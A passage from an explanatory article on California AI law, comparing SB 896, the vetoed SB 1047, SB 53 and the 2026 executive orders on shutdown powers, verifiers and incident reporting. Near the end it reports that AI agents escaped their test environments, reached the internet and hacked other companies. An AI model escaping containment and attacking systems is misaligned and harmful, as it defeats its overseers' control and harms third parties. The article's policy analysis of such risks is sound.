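Other tasks concerned the state's own use of GenAI. GovOps and the departments working with it had to give employees access to vetted tools and expand training. They also had to develop a pilot website or app that would organize services around events such as losing a home in a disaster or looking for a job. If that pilot uses GenAI to answer residents' questions, SB 896's disclaimer rule will apply. CDT also had to issue guidance on watermarking images and video that AI had generated or significantly manipulated. The guidance could cover material that SB 896 does not, because the order does not limit the guidance to services and benefits.

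No results of these tasks appear to have been published. Agencies may still have met the deadline, since the contracting recommendations were for the governor and the order did not require their publication. The September order lists what agencies produced under the 2023 order, including purchasing guidelines, workforce reports and pilot projects, but mentions N-5-26 only as an instruction from Newsom. The California Department of Technology has separately set up a shared contract process for GenAI office software, but its *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* attributes this to another order, N-30-25.

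Neither of Newsom's 2026 orders mentions SB 896. Both trace the state's work on GenAI to the 2023 order, and N-5-26 lists some of the pilots that followed, including projects to reduce highway congestion, improve road safety and speed up permits for rebuilding. The disclaimer requirement is the part of SB 896 with the clearest visible effect on agencies' rules, but Newsom's signing message left it out and described the act as a requirement to update reports.

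## How does it compare with SB 1047 and the frontier AI laws that followed?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the day he signed SB 896. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have placed safety duties on the companies developing the most expensive AI models. The Legislature passed SB 896 on 28 August 2024 and SB 1047 on 29 August. Neither bill depended on the other, so Newsom could have signed both.

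### The announcement of 29 September 2024

The governor's office announced the signing of SB 896 and the veto of SB 1047 in one press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024). The release opens with two steps on catastrophic risk. Newsom had recruited three experts to help design guardrails for GenAI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had also ordered agencies to expand their assessment of possible catastrophes, and the release links that work to SB 896. It covers the veto soon afterwards and mentions the disclaimer rule only in a list of signed bills near the end.

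Dodd introduced SB 896 five weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so he can't have written it as part of an alternative, although this arrangement makes it look like one. The new risk assessments didn't depend on SB 896 either, because the 2023 order already required Cal OES to plan assessments of infrastructure beyond energy, and Newsom could have ordered the water and communications studies without a new law.

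In his veto message, as quoted in the release, Newsom objected that SB 1047 based its duties on a model's size and did not consider whether a system was used in risky settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data. He said the bill therefore applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Newsom described the bill accurately, but his objection is weak for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. A model that can give working instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it to summarize email. His test suits tools such as a fraud score for benefit claims, where the harm depends on the decision the score is used to make. SB 1120, which he also signed that month, takes that approach to health insurers' use of AI. Dodd's first draft of SB 896 did the same for state agencies, but those rules were removed in May, so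 the signed bill did not regulate the high-risk uses that Newsom said mattered.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a new version of such a model if the further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, GovOps could have changed the thresholds for operations, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

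Most of SB 1047's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The same thresholds applied to harm from a model acting, with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

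Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish it with any necessary redactions. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions that would lead to a shutdown, and address the possibility of someone using the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

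Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill's strictest provision prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, and would have left courts to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

SB 1047's checks would have continued after a model's release. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined the developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed a yearly statement to the Attorney General. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as theft of the model or a critical failure of its controls, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

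SB 1047 would have protected employees and contractors who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, including warnings about a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law. Developers would also have had to offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. Other violations could have led to court orders, but not these penalties.

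| | SB 896 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | State agencies | Developers of covered models, their auditors, and operators of large computing clusters |
| What triggers a duty | Standing duties to study and consider GenAI; for the disclaimer, a GenAI message about services and benefits | Training or releasing a covered model, a safety incident, or renting out enough computing power to train one |
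| What must be done | Analyze threats, update a report, consider purchases and regulations, label messages | Write and follow a protocol, test the model, be able to shut it down, report incidents |
| Who checks | No named enforcer; the Legislature gets a yearly summary from Cal OES | A yearly independent auditor and the Attorney General |
| What follows a breach | No stated penalty | Civil penalties, damages and court orders |

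Both bills refer to mass casualties and critical infrastructure, and they define AI in almost the same words. Suppose someone used a covered model to attack several water systems. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to test for that ability in advance, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and report the attack if it raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 896, Cal OES should have analyzed this kind of threat and advised the governor. But SB 896 gives Cal OES no power to demand a developer's test results, so the help it received from frontier model companies in 2024 was presumably voluntary.

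### Two readings of the contrast

Dodd's office called SB 896 "a first step", and the two advocacy groups that registered support also treated it as useful. On this view, California was sensible to start with its own agencies, where it could set rules without a new regulator or a fight with industry. Newsom's office made a related case for waiting to regulate frontier models, and its September release promised guardrails based on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of what the models could do.

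The less generous reading is that SB 896 helped Newsom appear to act on catastrophic risk while he left open the contested question of what developers must do. This is an inference from the announcement and the two texts, not a published criticism of SB 896. The announcement supports it somewhat, since it presents the bill mainly as a response to catastrophic risk, but the bill only requires the state to study that risk. The lack of opposition is only weak evidence that the bill was well designed, because AI companies had little reason to fight a bill that placed no duties on them.

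The first reading fits the text of SB 896 better, although the press release supports the second. Dodd's aims were modest from the start, and nothing in SB 896 prevented the state from regulating developers as well. Newsom signed a frontier AI law the next year, although it was weaker than SB 1047 in several respects.

### SB 53 and the 2026 laws on outside checks

Newsom had asked Li, Chayes and Cuéllar to help lead the work that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, built on the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it later that year, and it took effect in 2026.

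*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), explains that under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain ways to verify what the companies report. The report argues that this will produce evidence for better laws later, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also calls for California to improve independent testing and get fuller information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, a co-author, has since joined the AI developer Anthropic.

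SB 53 gives Cal OES the new role of receiving safety reports from AI developers. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Legislature (2025) committee analysis. Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also protects whistleblowers and allows the Attorney General to seek civil penalties.

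These reports could give Cal OES evidence it has no power to collect under SB 896. For instance, if a developer reported that its model had helped someone break into a power company's network, Cal OES could presumably use the report in its next infrastructure analysis. It is unclear whether Cal OES has done this. The public would have trouble finding out, because SB 53 exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law and SB 896 provides legislators with only a high-level summary.

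The findings of *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as essential for authorities to learn of emerging risks. They also acknowledge that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026, both about who checks AI. Senator Jerry McNerney, whose bill on AI in critical infrastructure had died the month before, wrote SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations with the expertise to assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence.

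Neither system is likely to be working yet. Governor Newsom gave GovOps until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to finish the groundwork for the second law. Certifying verifiers also does not oblige developers to hire them, and Newsom was still asking for advice on whether to require that.

### The return of the shutdown idea

Newsom asked for that advice in Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the events behind it. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and hacked other companies. A researcher had also resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone. Kuang notes that some of the measures Newsom now wanted to explore had been in the bill he vetoed two years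 earlier.

The order itself imposed no duties on developers. It instructed GovOps, in consultation with Cal OES, to advise by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effect of four changes to state law:

- stationing independent verifiers inside the labs of large developers;
- having verifiers check the safety documents that developers must already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verifier would test regularly;
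- widening the definition of reportable incidents to cover a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model.

The last request suggests that SB 53 did not clearly cover the recent escapes. SB 1047 might have, because its definition of a safety incident included critical failures of technical controls and a covered model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the developer would have had to report such an escape only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which could have led to arguments over individual cases.

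Newsom released GovOps's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The table compares its main recommendations, as summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), with SB 1047 and existing laws.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Enacted by December 2026 | Recommended in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
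| Safety rules | Developers write protocols that must meet a standard of reasonable care | Large developers write their own safety frameworks (SB 53) | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Systems for certifying verifiers and registering auditors (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To Cal OES within 15 days, with a faster alert for imminent threats (SB 53) | Broader reporting |
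| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No kill-switch requirement | Verified shutdown plans, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that builds its successors | The protocol must address the risk | No cap | State power to cap it |

GovOps went well beyond SB 1047 on model shutdowns and on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 let the developer decide when to shut a model down, unless a court intervened, and set no limit on recursive self-improvement.

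The governor's office published a selection of favorable reactions, *What they are saying* (2026). Even there, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI noted that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. That choice matters because a developer that picks and pays its own verifier can look for a lenient one. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agreed that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to bring a company under the rules, whatever its revenue. It also urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

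As of early December 2026, these proposals are still recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature starting in January to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law.

### Would federal law override these rules?

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), President Donald Trump called for Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. However, the order bars the officials drafting the legislative proposal from targeting otherwise lawful state rules on "State government procurement and use of AI" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). SB 896 fits that exception closely. The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* argues that the same exception permits state laws on police use of AI, including disclosure rules.

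The White House kept the exception in its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as nonbinding. According to another law firm, ZwillGen, states could still govern their own use of AI through purchasing and in services such as policing and public education. Under the framework, Congress would preempt state regulation of AI development, which puts SB 53 at much greater risk than SB 896.

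The same difference appears in a June 2026 House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). SB 896 would probably survive because it regulates how agencies use AI, while SB 53 and most of the November recommendations would be obvious candidates for preemption. In return, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

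*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. It is unclear whether the draft would also override a state's rules for its own agencies. If it would, California could argue that Congress may override state law only by regulating private parties, and that a state's labels on its own letters and chatbots are outside that power.
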